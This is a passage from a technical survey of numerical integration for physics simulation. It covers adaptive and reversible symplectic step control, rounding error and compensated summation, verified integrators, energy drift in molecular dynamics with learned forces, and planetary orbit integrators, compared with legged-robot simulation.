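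Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, built such an integrator for robots. It takes one full step and, from the same starting state, two half-steps. The difference between the final positions estimates the error. If it exceeds the user's tolerance, the program rejects the step and tries again with a length of roughly

$$h_{\text{new}} = h\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{estimated error}}}.$$

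Each trial step solves a convex optimization problem with a single minimum that the solver can always reach, even with large steps and stiff contacts. The error estimate leaves out velocities because they change so abruptly in an impact that including them would force tiny steps. This made contact-heavy simulations more than ten times faster.

Kurtz and Castro tested energy conservation with an undamped soft ball that bounces 11 times in 10 seconds. The energy error was proportional to the time step with the first-order method, and to the square of the time step with a second-order version. They still prefer the first-order method because the second-order version was 5 to 20 times slower on a pile of hard objects, where stability rather than accuracy limited its time step. They also think robotics rarely needs strict energy conservation.

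The hardest test in the CENIC paper recreates a real robot tipping kitchen utensils from a bin onto a wire dish rack. A fixed-step simulation needed 1 ms steps to remove all visible errors, and it ran at 21% of real-time speed. CENIC also removed them but ran at 342%, because it took long steps while little was happening and short ones during the collisions. But its tolerance limits only the estimated position error of each step. Energy errors with the same sign can still add up over a long run, and thin objects can still pass into each other.

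*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffMJX, a simulator that adds adaptive steps to MuJoCo XLA. MuJoCo XLA is a version of MuJoCo that can calculate gradients, which measure how a result changes with its inputs. DiffMJX is meant to make these gradients accurate enough for an optimizer to follow.

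A simple bounce shows how contact timing can give a gradient the wrong sign. A point moves down from height $q_0$ at constant speed 1 and rebounds elastically. After the bounce, its height at time $t$ should be $t - q_0$, so starting higher means ending lower. But a fixed-step simulator reverses the velocity only at the end of a step. Unless a small increase in the starting height shifts the impact to another step, it raises the whole computed path, and the point ends higher. Smaller steps do not correct the sign.

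With penalty contact, the force varies continuously, and Paulus and colleagues found that smaller steps reduce the gradient error. For a bouncing cube, adaptive steps reduced the errors in both the result and its gradient by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computation. They then used DiffMJX to infer the size of a real 10 cm cube from recordings of throws onto a table. The estimates were about 5% off with fixed steps and significantly more accurate with adaptive steps.

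## How changing steps, unfinished solves and rounding weaken the guarantee

Shortening the time step during a collision makes a simulation more accurate, but changing the step can worsen a symplectic integrator's energy conservation in smooth motion. The modified Hamiltonian depends on the step size, so each change of step also changes the energy function that the integrator nearly conserves. Programs also depart from the theory by stopping their work on implicit equations before they reach the exact solution, and by rounding almost every number they compute.

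### Long steps out, short steps back

Take the mass on a spring, with mass and frequency both equal to 1. A Störmer–Verlet step of size $h$ conserves $p^2 + (1-h^2/4)\,q^2$. Suppose the mass starts at $q=0$ and moves outward in 8 steps of about 0.196, which bring it exactly to its turning point. It then returns to $q=0$ in 16 steps of about 0.098. Applying the conservation law separately to each half of the trip gives

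$$\frac{p_{\text{end}}^2}{p_{\text{start}}^2} = \frac{1-h_{\text{back}}^2/4}{1-h_{\text{out}}^2/4} \approx 1.0073.$$

If the program repeats this pattern, the energy grows by 0.73% every half oscillation and more than fourfold over 100 oscillations. With either step size alone, the energy would stay within 1% forever. Every step is still symplectic, so it preserves areas exactly even as the energy grows. *Symplectic integrators with adaptive time steps* (2011) attributes the disappointing record of variable-step symplectic methods to two kinds of cause, one of which is a step size that depends only on time, as it does here.

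### Measured drift on an eccentric orbit

An elongated planetary orbit is a good reason to vary the step. At an eccentricity of 0.8, the planet's greatest distance from the sun is nine times its smallest, and the timescale of its motion varies by a factor of 27. A fixed step has to be short enough for the closest approach, so the program wastes most of its steps on the slow part of the orbit. Moan and Niesen (2014), in *On an asymptotic method for computing the modified energy for symplectic methods*, tracked the modified energy of such orbits in 120-digit arithmetic. With fixed steps, its drift shrank exponentially as the step became smaller. But at any given step size, the drift grew with the eccentricity, and beyond a critical eccentricity the orbit became unstable.

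Setting each step from the planet's current distance $r$, the obvious remedy, can make the energy error drift. Hairer and Söderlind (2005), in *Explicit, Time Reversible, Adaptive Step Size Control*, credit Gladman, Duncan and Candy in 1991 and Calvo and Sanz-Serna in 1993 with first observing that standard step-size control destroys the good long-run behaviour. Lee, Duncan and Levison (1997), in *Variable Timestep Integrators for Long-Term Orbital Integrations*, show the effect for an orbit of eccentricity 0.5. With 4,000 equal Störmer–Verlet steps per orbit, the energy error did not drift. When they made the step proportional to $r^{3/2}$, with nearly the same number of steps per orbit, the error was smaller at first but grew steadily.

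The drift comes from measuring $r$ only at the start of each step. As the planet approaches the sun, $r$ is largest at the start of the step, so the step is slightly too long. On the way out, $r$ is smallest at the start, so the step is slightly too short. This is a weaker version of the spring's long steps out and short steps back, and the energy errors from the two halves of the orbit no longer cancel.

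The leading term of the modified Hamiltonian gives the size of the effect. For the steps that Lee and colleagues used, the energy drifts by about 2 parts in a billion per orbit. The fixed-step error stays below 7 parts in a million, so the drift overtakes it after about 3,000 orbits. The drift per orbit is proportional to the cube of the step size, so steps ten times as long increase it to 2 parts in a million.

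### Choosing steps that work in both directions

One repair is to make the step length depend equally on the old and new states, for example by averaging the lengths that the rule gives for each. A run backwards in time then uses the same steps, and the errors on the way in cancel those on the way out. Hut, Makino and McMillan proposed this in 1995, and Lee and colleagues found that it usually reduced the drift to a negligible level. However, the program has to iterate because the new state is unknown when the step begins. Hairer and Stoffer (1997) showed that a symmetric method with reversible steps formally solves a nearby equation that is also reversible.

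Hairer and Söderlind avoid the iteration by treating the step size as part of the simulated state. The program stores a step density $\rho$, takes steps of length $h = \varepsilon/\rho$ with a small constant $\varepsilon$, and updates the density between steps. For an orbit, their rule is

$$\rho_{n+1/2} = \rho_{n-1/2} - \frac{3\varepsilon}{2}\,\frac{p_n\cdot q_n}{q_n\cdot q_n}.$$

When the planet moves away from the sun, $p\cdot q$ is positive, so the density falls and the steps become longer. Reversing the momentum changes the sign of the update, and the program retraces the same steps. In a test with eccentricity 0.8 and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the energy error stayed bounded and the position error grew only in proportion to time, as with fixed steps. This behaviour has been proved for a broad class of integrable reversible systems, but the proof does not directly cover the test orbit because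 its frequencies do not meet one of the conditions.

Another repair changes the clock instead of the step. Let $\tau$ be an artificial time that advances in equal steps, and let real time advance at a rate $dt/d\tau = s(q)$, where $s$ is small near the sun. Reich and, independently, Hairer, in *Variable time step integration with symplectic methods*, use the Hamiltonian

$$K = s(q)\,\bigl(H(q,p) - E_0\bigr),$$

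where $E_0$ is the initial energy. Its gradient is $s\nabla H + (H-E_0)\nabla s$. On the true path $H = E_0$, so the last term vanishes and $K$ generates the original motion on the new clock. A symplectic integrator with a fixed step in $\tau$ nearly conserves $K$, and therefore keeps $H$ close to $E_0$. The last term is not exactly zero in the simulation, but the program has to keep it, because the step is not symplectic without it. That term also mixes positions with momenta, so a method that was explicit for $H$ may become implicit for $K$. Reich's simplest version has only order 1.

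Lee and colleagues keep real time and split the force instead. They write the sun's pull as a sum of smooth pieces, each of which acts only within a certain distance, and apply each piece with its own fixed step, half as long as the previous one. Far from the sun, the program uses only the longest step, and closer in it automatically takes shorter ones. The whole scheme is symplectic and reversible. In two tests whose closest approaches differed by a factor of 1,000, the energy did not drift and the largest energy error was almost the same in both.

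Reversibility is a weaker property than symplecticity. *Time-symmetric integration in astrophysics* (2017) analyses adaptive reversible methods on a pendulum and on the Hénon–Heiles problem. It finds that several do not conserve a modified energy to all orders, and recommends symplectic methods where possible.

All these repairs apply to methods that already behave well over long runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Time-Stepping in the Chaotic Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (Saz Ulibarrena and Portegies Zwart, 2025) instead starts with Hermite, a common method in astronomy whose usual variable steps are not reversible. It trains a neural network to choose one of ten accuracy settings before each step, rewarding small energy errors and large steps. The results were competitive with existing methods. The network is trained to control the energy error, but no conservation law limits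 that error in situations outside its training.

### Stopping an implicit solve early

An implicit method conserves energy only as far as the program solves its equation. For a discrete gradient step, the connection is exact. If the solver stops with a leftover $r$, so that $y' = y + hJ\,\overline\nabla H + r$, the energy changes by

$$H(y')-H(y) = \overline\nabla H\cdot r.$$

A tolerance limits the size of $r$ in each step but not its direction. If the energy errors keep the same sign, a relative error of one part in a million per step can add up to a change comparable to the initial energy after a million steps.

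The implicit midpoint rule, applied to the spring, shows how such a bias arises. Fixed-point iteration puts a guess for the new state into the right-hand side of the formula and uses the result as the next guess. In the table, the first guess is the old state, the iteration stops after a fixed number of passes, and $h\omega = 0.1$.

| Passes | Energy change per step | Steps until the energy changes by 1% |
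|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1% | 1 |
| 2 | $+2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 400 |
| 3 | $-2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 400 |
| 4 | $-6.2\times10^{-8}$ | 160,000 |
| 5 | $+6.2\times10^{-8}$ | 160,000 |

One pass is explicit Euler. Any fixed number of passes gives an explicit method that creates or destroys energy at a constant relative rate, and adding one pass can turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. Newton's method would solve this linear equation in one pass, but one pass does not solve the equation exactly when the forces are nonlinear, as in VIMPPI, which applies only one correction per step.

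Even a solve that continues almost to the limit of the computer's precision can be biased. *Achieving Brouwer's Law with Implicit Runge–Kutta Methods* (Hairer, McLachlan and Razakarivony, 2008) reports a run of 140 million steps on the Hénon–Heiles problem, using a symplectic implicit method of order 8. The steps were small enough that the method's own energy error was only about $10^{-18}$, well below the rounding error. The solver stopped when two successive guesses differed by less than about $2\times10^{-16}$. At first the energy error wandered randomly, but later a steady drift of $7.5\times10^{-21}$ per step dominated, adding up to about 8 parts in a trillion of the energy over the whole run. An explicit symplectic method of the same order showed no such drift.

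They found two causes. Fixed-point iteration approaches the solution along a preferred direction, so the errors it leaves are not random. The method's coefficients also have no exact binary form, so the program used the same slightly wrong values at every step, which made the method not quite symplectic. The explicit method stays symplectic even with rounded coefficients because it is a composition of Störmer–Verlet steps.

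The remedy has two parts:

- **Iterate until nothing improves.** The solver stops only when two successive guesses are identical or their difference no longer shrinks. This removes the need to choose a tolerance.
- **Restore the missing digits.** The program splits each coefficient into a part that the computer can store exactly and a small remainder, and adds the two contributions separately.

The second change helped much more than the first, but removing the drift took both. Together they increased computing time by 17% for the order-8 method and 19% for an order-12 method. The final guesses still differed in 0.4% of the steps, by a few units in the last binary place, but these errors caused no drift because they were not biased toward either sign.

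### Brouwer's law

Once the bias is gone, the rounding errors themselves remain. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the change that rounding makes to the modified energy in step $k$. Assume that these changes are independent, have a mean of zero and have a typical size $\sigma$. After $n$ steps, the mean square of their sum is

$$\overline{(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_n)^2} = \sum_k\overline{\varepsilon_k^2} + \sum_{j\ne k}\overline{\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k} = n\sigma^2.$$

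The cross terms average to zero because positive and negative products are equally likely. The typical energy error is therefore $\sigma\sqrt n$, a result known as Brouwer's law after a 1937 paper on planetary calculations. If each step also has a constant bias $b$, it adds an error of $bn$, which exceeds the random part after about $(\sigma/b)^2$ steps. If $b$ is a thousandth of $\sigma$, this happens after about a million steps.

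Rounding changes a number by at most about $6\times10^{-8}$ of its value in single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits, and $1.1\times10^{-16}$ in double precision, which has 53. The table uses these figures as the relative energy error per step and assumes 1,000 steps per simulated second.

| Steps | Simulated time | 24-bit, random | 24-bit, same sign | 53-bit, random | 53-bit, same sign |
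|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 17 minutes | 0.006% | 6% | $1\times10^{-13}$ | $1\times10^{-10}$ |
| $10^9$ | 12 days | 0.2% | useless | $4\times10^{-12}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 32 years | 6% | useless | $1\times10^{-10}$ | $1\times10^{-4}$ |

These estimates are rough because a real step involves many operations. They suggest that rounding has little effect on the energy of a short robot simulation, even in single precision, unless the errors tend to have the same sign.

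The position error grows faster than the energy error because an orbit with slightly wrong energy has a slightly wrong period, so the planet gets steadily further ahead or behind. If the energy error grows as $t^{1/2}$, the position error grows as $t^{3/2}$. Sharp and Vaillancourt, in *The error growth of some symplectic explicit Runge-Kutta Nystrom methods*, give this rate for simulations where random rounding dominates. Where the method's own error dominates, they give growth in proportion to $t$.

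Brouwer's law also requires the motion to stay in a bounded region. If the whole system drifts away from the origin, its coordinates grow, and so do the rounding errors. Hairer and colleagues expect the energy error to grow as $t^{3/2}$ then, and they removed the net momentum from their simulation of the outer planets to prevent this drift.

### Compensated summation

Small steps cause their own rounding problem, because each step adds a tiny change to a much larger number. Suppose a body is 100 metres from the origin and moves at 1 millimetre per second. With millisecond steps, it should advance 1 micrometre per step. But near 100 metres, neighbouring single-precision values are 7.6 micrometres apart, so each addition rounds back to the old position and the body never moves.

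Compensated summation saves the part that rounding removes. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the integrator computes and $c$ the leftover from the previous step. The program calculates

$$d = \Delta + c, \qquad q' = q + d, \qquad c' = d - (q'-q).$$

On a computer, $c'$ holds what rounding lost in the addition to $q$, though in exact arithmetic it would be zero. The slow body stays in place for three steps while $c$ grows to 3 micrometres. In the fourth step $d$ reaches 4 micrometres, more than half the spacing, so the position moves up by one full spacing, 7.6 micrometres. The leftover of $-3.6$ micrometres carries into the next step, which keeps the average speed right.

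This takes four additions instead of one. A compiler that may rearrange arithmetic can simplify $c'$ to zero, which undoes the method, so programmers have to forbid that simplification.

For a rounding unit $u$, compensation reduces the energy error per step from about $u$ to about $uh$. After a time $t$ there have been $t/h$ steps, so Brouwer's law gives

$$u\sqrt{t/h} \quad\text{without compensation,}\qquad u\sqrt{ht} \quad\text{with it.}$$

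Smaller steps therefore reduce the accumulated rounding error if compensation is used, but increase it otherwise. Hairer and colleagues used compensation in all their tests. With the improved order-12 method, they repeated the Hénon–Heiles simulation from 1,000 slightly different starting points. After 400,000 steps, the energy errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1.3\times10^{-15}$ and a mean close to zero.

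### Exactly reversible steps on an integer grid

Störmer–Verlet retraces its path in exact arithmetic if the program reverses the velocities, but rounding breaks this symmetry. Adding a number in floating-point arithmetic and then subtracting it does not always restore the original value. Integer addition has no such problem. In 1993, Levesque and Verlet used this to build a reversible integrator for molecules. It stores positions as whole numbers on a very fine grid and computes

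$$r_{n+1} = 2r_n - r_{n-1} + [h^2F_n],$$

where $F_n$ is the acceleration at $r_n$ and the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest grid point. The program calculates the acceleration in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with rounding errors. But it depends only on the middle position $r_n$, so the program makes exactly the same errors in both directions. Swapping $r_{n+1}$ and $r_{n-1}$ runs the simulation backwards, and every bit returns to its earlier value.

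*JANUS* (Rein and Tamayo, 2017) extended the idea to planetary systems. JANUS also stores velocities on a grid. Each basic step is a half-drift, a kick and a half-drift, with every change rounded to the grid before the program adds it. Composing these steps gives methods of orders from 2 to 10. In one test, 1,000 particles collapsed under their own gravity for 500 steps, and the program then reversed all the velocities. After another 500 steps, JANUS recovered the initial state to the last bit, while ordinary leapfrog did not.

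Exact reversibility means that two different states can never lead to the same next state, because the backward step could not return to both. JANUS therefore preserves the number of grid states in any patch, a discrete version of preserving phase-space volume. Ordinary rounding can merge two states, and Rein and Tamayo point out that it could even move a chaotic path onto a state the path has already visited, after which the simulation would repeat forever.

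Energy is still not conserved exactly, because the rounded forces do not come from any smooth potential. Rein and Tamayo simulated the Solar System for 300 million years with the order-6 version and steps of 0.6 days. In 24 runs, the relative energy error grew as the square root of time and ended near $10^{-10}$. By Brouwer's law, errors of $10^{-16}$ per step over 180 billion steps should grow to about $4\times10^{-11}$, which is similar. Each run took 41 days. Common planetary codes take about the same time per step but can use steps ten times as long.

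JANUS requires forces that depend only on position, which excludes friction. Friction brings different motions to the same state of rest, so a simulation of a damped machine should not be reversible.

### A machine-checked proof for leapfrog

The theorems on symplectic integrators describe ideal formulas, so a proof about an actual program also has to cover rounding errors and possible bugs. *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Kellison and Appel, 2022) gives such a proof for a short C program. The proof was written in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every logical step. The program uses Störmer–Verlet in single precision to simulate a spring with frequency 1, starting from $q=1$ and $p=0$ and taking 1,000 steps of 1/32.

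The theorem states that the final position and momentum lie within 0.0308 of the exact solution. The proof has four main parts:

1. The C code performs exactly the floating-point operations of a simple mathematical model.
2. In each step, rounding moves the state by at most $1.4\times10^{-7}$ from the result in exact arithmetic.
3. In each step, the exact formula differs from the true motion by at most $h^3$, or $3.1\times10^{-5}$.
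4. One step enlarges an existing error by a factor of at most 1.0000039.

Adding up the worst-case errors gives a total of at most 0.0306 from the method and 0.00014 from rounding. This bound is cautious, because the actual error, estimated from leapfrog's known timing error on this spring, is about 0.0013.

Part 4 allows the state to grow by 0.38% over 1,000 steps, and by more in a longer run, so the proof does not establish a conservation law. In exact arithmetic, the conserved quantity $p^2 + (1-h^2/4)\,q^2$ would limit the growth to 0.012% over any number of steps. With rounding, a proof based on that quantity would still need a limit on the run's length, because in the worst case all rounding errors have the same sign.

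The result relies on formal definitions of the C language and of standard floating-point arithmetic. It also assumes 6 axioms of classical logic and 74 about Coq's built-in numbers. Connecting the main loop's 12 lines of C to the mathematical model took 30 lines of proof, but Kellison and Appel say that another equation or solver would require substantial new work.

Other machine-checked results cover harder equations. *Trusting Computations* (2012) verifies a C program for the wave equation, covering both rounding and the method's own error. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a solver and certify the computations behind a proof of chaos in the Lorenz equations. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) uses the same system. These results are mainly about accuracy, but when an optimizer searches a simulator,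 the question is how much spurious energy the simulator can produce.

Extending such a proof to a robot simulator that handles contact and runs on a graphics processor (GPU) would be much harder. The error analysis assumes the forces change smoothly enough to limit how fast nearby motions separate. The contact spring in the earlier example has a frequency of 1,000 radians per second, so the standard general bound allows errors to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$ in one second of contact. A useful theorem would therefore have to limit the energy directly instead of comparing the computed path with the true one. It would also have to cover contact solves that stop after a fixed number of passes.

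On a GPU, many threads may add forces in an order that changes from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In single precision, adding $2^{-24}$ to 1 twice gives 1, but adding the two small numbers first gives $1+2^{-23}$. Kellison and Appel's proof follows one fixed sequence of operations, but a proof for a GPU simulator would have to hold for every order in which the threads might add the forces.

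## Where symplectic integration became standard: molecules and planets

The method Newton used for planets, now called Störmer–Verlet, is also the usual integrator for molecular dynamics, the simulation of atoms by Newton's laws. Loup Verlet used it in 1967 to simulate 864 atoms of a fluid resembling argon. His version stores only positions and computes each new position from the last two and the current force.

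Three widely used molecular programs, GROMACS, LAMMPS and OpenMM, do not all compute velocities at the same point in the time step. *Molecular Dynamics*, a chapter of the GROMACS manual, gives leapfrog as the default, with velocities half a step away from the positions. OpenMM's *Integrators* describes the same scheme. For constant-energy runs, LAMMPS's *fix nve command* uses velocity Verlet, the kick-drift-kick form. From matching starting states, all three programs give the same positions apart from rounding.

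### Why the step is about a femtosecond

The fastest motion in most biological molecules is the stretching of bonds to hydrogen atoms, with a period of about 10 femtoseconds (fs, $10^{-15}$ s). OpenMM's tutorial *Selecting Values for Simulation Parameters* recommends a step between a tenth and a fifth of the shortest period, here 1 to 2 fs. Störmer–Verlet becomes unstable at $h\omega = 2$, which corresponds to a step of about 3.2 fs. The default step is 1 fs in GROMACS's *Molecular dynamics parameters (.mdp options)* and, for one common choice of units, in LAMMPS's *timestep command*. At 1 fs per step, a microsecond of simulated time takes a billion steps.

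Fixing the lengths of bonds to hydrogen atoms, for example with the SHAKE algorithm, often allows time steps twice as long. Users can also shift some mass from heavier atoms to the hydrogens bonded to them, which slows the remaining fast motions without changing the molecule's total mass. With both changes, OpenMM's setup tool uses 4 fs steps for runs at constant temperature.

### Correct statistics instead of exact paths

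Atoms in a liquid collide constantly, and each collision amplifies small errors, so the computed positions are soon unrelated to the exact ones. This rarely matters, because researchers want averages such as the pressure or the rate of diffusion, and they often choose the starting velocities at random anyway.

Such averages can still be accurate because of the modified Hamiltonian. As long as it stays nearly constant, the simulated atoms behave like a liquid with a slightly different energy function, so the averages change only slightly. A run may still be too short to visit all the important states, which is a separate problem in molecular simulation.

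### Energy drift as a routine test

Most production runs use a thermostat, an algorithm that exchanges energy with an imaginary heat bath to keep the temperature near a chosen value. To test the integration, users switch the thermostat off and record the total energy. OpenMM's tutorial does this for a small peptide over 100 picoseconds (1 ps = 1,000 fs). The total energy drifted very little with 1 fs steps and by about 1 kJ/mol for the whole molecule with 4 fs steps. For comparison, the average kinetic energy of one atom at room temperature is about 3.7 kJ/mol.

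In a constant-energy run, energy drift must be negligible over the whole run. With a thermostat, it only has to be negligible over the time the thermostat takes to respond, which is 1 ps by default in OpenMM's setup tool. The tutorial therefore recommends steps of 1 to 2 fs or less for constant-energy runs. It also warns against reporting drift as a single rate, because drift often does not grow in proportion to time.

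Some energy drift comes from the force calculation. GROMACS reuses a list of nearby atom pairs for several steps, so it occasionally misses a pair that has just come within range. The default limit on the resulting error is 0.005 kJ/mol per picosecond per particle according to its options page, but the reference manual gives the same number per nanosecond, which is a thousand times stricter. Even at the looser limit, an atom would take about 750 ps to gain as much energy as its thermal kinetic energy, and the actual drift is 10 to 100 times smaller, according to the options page.

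Drift can also be low because errors cancel. In the manual's test on water, the drift was small even with no safety margin on the pair list, because missed hydrogen–hydrogen pairs added energy and missed oxygen–hydrogen pairs removed it.

### Learned forces that no energy produces

Many molecular simulations now take their forces from neural networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. The network can either predict the energy, whose negative gradient gives the forces, or predict the forces directly. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), computing the gradient takes two to three times as long as a direct prediction.

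Directly predicted forces need not be the gradient of any energy function. A kick is symplectic only if the matrix of force derivatives is symmetric, which is guaranteed for gradients but not for forces in general. Without an energy function, the integrator also has no modified Hamiltonian to conserve.

A slight asymmetry can have a large effect. Suppose a mass circles the origin under a spring force, and a faulty model adds a sideways force 0.4% as strong in the direction the mass is circling. Each turn raises the energy by $2\pi \times 0.4\%$, or about 2.5%. If the mass circles the other way, the same sideways force opposes its motion, and it loses energy at the same rate. A smaller time step does not help, because the energy also changes in the exact solution of these equations.

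Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured the effect in liquid water. They trained two versions of the PET network, one with gradient forces and one with direct forces (PET-NC), and tested ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model. The antisymmetric part of the force derivatives was only 0.4% of the total for PET-NC and 1.5% for ORB.

In constant-energy runs, the water's temperature fluctuated around its starting value when forces were computed from the gradient of the energy. But it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond with PET-NC, and ten times faster with ORB, which was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on this water dataset.

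A thermostat can remove the heat. The table shows how far the average temperature was from the 300 K target with a thermostat. The Langevin thermostat acts on each atom separately, and the global thermostat rescales all the velocities together.

| Thermostat and response time | PET-NC | ORB |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin, 1,000 fs | +12.8 K | +51.0 K |
| Langevin, 100 fs | +1.4 K | +4.2 K |
| Langevin, 10 fs | +0.1 K | +0.4 K |
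| Global, 10 fs | +0.3 K | +1.0 K |
| Global, hydrogen atoms only | −4.4 K | +36.2 K |
| Global, oxygen atoms only | +9.9 K | −70 K |

The strongest Langevin setting gave the right temperature but slowed diffusion by a factor of about five, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. The global thermostat disturbed the motion less, but under ORB the hydrogen atoms ended up more than 100 degrees hotter than the oxygen atoms, even though the average temperature was correct.

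Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. Their combined model moves the atoms with direct forces and applies a correction from the gradient forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those with gradient forces throughout, and the runs took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Direct-force models remain in use. *ADAPT* (2025) presents one that found low-energy structures better than a gradient-based model, and cites analyses in which accurate direct forces remained usable in dynamics. Non-gradient forces cause less trouble in a structure search than in a long simulation, but they can still push atoms around a loop and keep them from settling.

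Other work found that gradient forces are not sufficient either:

- **The energy must be smooth.** *From Evaluation to Design* tested a model in which each atom interacts with a fixed number of nearest neighbours. When one neighbour replaced another, the energy function was not smooth, and runs of 100 ps failed to conserve energy. As *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) reports, a smooth version of the neighbour rule fixed this.
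- **Training matters.** In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), a fully trained model of silicon drifted by only thousandths of a millielectronvolt (meV) per atom per picosecond. An under-trained version of the same model drifted more than 100 times as fast. PET-NC's heating of water corresponds to about 0.9 meV per atom per picosecond in kinetic energy alone.
- **Blending forces can break conservation.** Some programs use an accurate model in one region, a fast one elsewhere, and a weight $w$ to mix them. The gradient of the mixed energy $wE_1 + (1-w)E_2$ contains the term $(E_1-E_2)\nabla w$, which simple force mixing omits. In tests by *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials* (2025), force mixing heated the system and violated momentum conservation, while mixing the energies preserved both quantities.

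The constant-energy test now checks the model as well as the integrator. *EquiFiLM* (2026) distinguishes the band of energy fluctuations caused by the time step from a steady drift, which it attributes to non-gradient forces. In its 1.5 ps run, the band was 0.18 meV per atom wide and the drift was at most 0.010 meV per atom. Drift can have other causes, such as missed atom pairs, so *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) recommends also measuring the work the forces do around closed loops.

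A model's forces can conserve energy without matching the energy it predicts, so comparing the forces with the predicted energy is a slightly different test. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) constructs two models of a pair of atoms with identical forces but different energies. Its consistency score is 1.00 for the model whose forces match its energy and 0.43 for the other. Neither model would heat the atoms, because both produce the same motion and their shared forces are the gradient of the first model's energy. The second model scores low only because its forces do not match its predicted energy, even though that energy is exactly right.

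### Splitting off the sun's pull

In the solar system, the sun's pull is far stronger than the planets' pulls on each other. Wisdom and Holman used this in 1991 to build a much more accurate splitting, and Kinoshita and colleagues independently developed the same kind of method. *WHFast* (Rein and Tamayo, 2015) describes a fast version that is now part of REBOUND, an open-source program for gravitational simulations.

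The splitting uses Jacobi coordinates, which measure each planet's position from the centre of mass of the sun and all the planets inside its orbit. Apart from the uniform motion of the whole system, the Hamiltonian then has two parts,

$$H = H_{\text{Kepler}} + H_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Under the Kepler part, each planet follows its own ellipse (or another two-body orbit), which the program can compute almost exactly. The interaction part contains the small pulls between planets and depends only on positions, so it gives a kick. Each time step consists of a half-step along the Kepler orbits, a full kick, and another half-step.

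If the planets had no mass, the kick would vanish and the step would be exact at any length. Every error term therefore contains a factor of $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the planets' pulls to the sun's, which is about 0.001 for Jupiter. The energy error is of order $\varepsilon h^2$, compared with $h^2$ for Störmer–Verlet, which splits kinetic from potential energy. If the other constants are similar, the new splitting can take steps about 30 times as long with the same energy error, although each step requires solving Kepler's equation iteratively.

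A change of variables at the start of the run, undone whenever the program outputs a result, removes most of the remaining error. With a corrector of order $K$, the error becomes

$$O(\varepsilon h^K) + O(\varepsilon^2h^2).$$

WHFast offers correctors up to order 11, but order 5 is just as accurate for planets of Jupiter's mass. Rein and Tamayo also improved the Kepler solver and the coordinate conversions, which removed a steady energy drift seen in other implementations. At small time steps, the only remaining error is random rounding error, which follows Brouwer's law.

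Integrators for planetary orbits do not strictly have to be symplectic. Hairer and Lubich (2004), in *Symmetric multistep methods over long times*, simulated 100,000 orbits with three methods of order 8 that calculate the next position from several earlier ones. The energy error stayed bounded with one symmetric method, grew exponentially with another, and drifted with a non-symmetric one. The method with bounded error was not symplectic, but its formula met an extra condition that keeps false oscillations between successive positions from growing.

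### Five billion years of planetary motion

Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, simulated 2,501 possible futures of the solar system over 5 billion years. Their symplectic method also splits the motion into Kepler orbits and the planets' small pulls on one another. The normal step was 0.025 years (about 9 days), or roughly ten steps per orbit of Mercury. The initial size of Mercury's orbit differed by only 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next.

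In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the sun. In one run, the disturbance spread to the other inner planets after about 3.3 billion years and made collisions with Earth possible.

Each full run takes about 200 billion steps. By Brouwer's law, rounding in double precision alone would give a relative energy error of about $5\times10^{-11}$.

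Even with energy this accurate, a single run is not a forecast, because small differences between inner-planet orbits grow by a factor of $e$ roughly every 5 million years. A difference of 0.38 millimetres becomes as large as Mercury's orbit within about 160 million years. As with molecules, the useful result is a statistic, in this case the share of simulated futures in which a collision is possible.

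### When two planets come close

The splitting fails in a close encounter. When two Earth-mass bodies at the Earth's distance from the sun are about 260,000 km apart, they pull on each other as strongly as the sun pulls on each of them. At a relative speed of 10 km/s, they travel almost 8 million km in a 9-day step, so a single step could skip the whole encounter.

Switching abruptly to another integrator would change the modified Hamiltonian each time. A hybrid method that Chambers published in 1999 instead divides the interaction energy $U$ of each pair of planets smoothly:

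$$U = K(d)\,U + [1-K(d)]\,U.$$

The weight $K$ is 1 when the distance $d$ is large and falls smoothly to 0 as the planets approach. The $K$ term stays in the kick, and the other term joins the Kepler motion. During an encounter, the program has to solve that combined motion with small, adaptive steps. Both parts still come from energy functions, so the method remains symplectic up to the error in that solution. REBOUND includes MERCURIUS, a hybrid of this kind, and IAS15, a very accurate adaptive method that is not symplectic.

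Three stars of equal mass are harder to simulate because no body dominates, so no part of the splitting is small. Close encounters also force the time step to vary by several orders of magnitude. For this problem, Saz Ulibarrena and Portegies Zwart accept a relative energy error of $10^{-4}$, citing an earlier comparison with arbitrary-precision simulations.

### How a legged robot differs

Molecules and planets suit symplectic integrators for reasons that mostly do not apply to a walking robot.

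| | Molecules | Planets | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces | Smooth, apart from cut-offs | Smooth between encounters | Change abruptly at footfalls |
| Outside control | None in constant-energy runs | None | Motors act throughout |
| Typical length | $10^9$ steps (1 microsecond at 1 fs) | $2\times10^{11}$ steps (5 billion years) | $10^4$ steps (20 s at 2 ms) |
| Sudden events | Few | Rare close encounters | Several footfalls per second |

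A small energy bias matters more in a longer run. At $h\omega = 0.1$, RK4 loses 0.014% of a spring's energy over the robot's 10,000 steps, but almost all of it over a billion steps. A robot simulation therefore gains little from bounded energy error in smooth motion, and each footfall can add more energy than RK4 would lose in the whole run.

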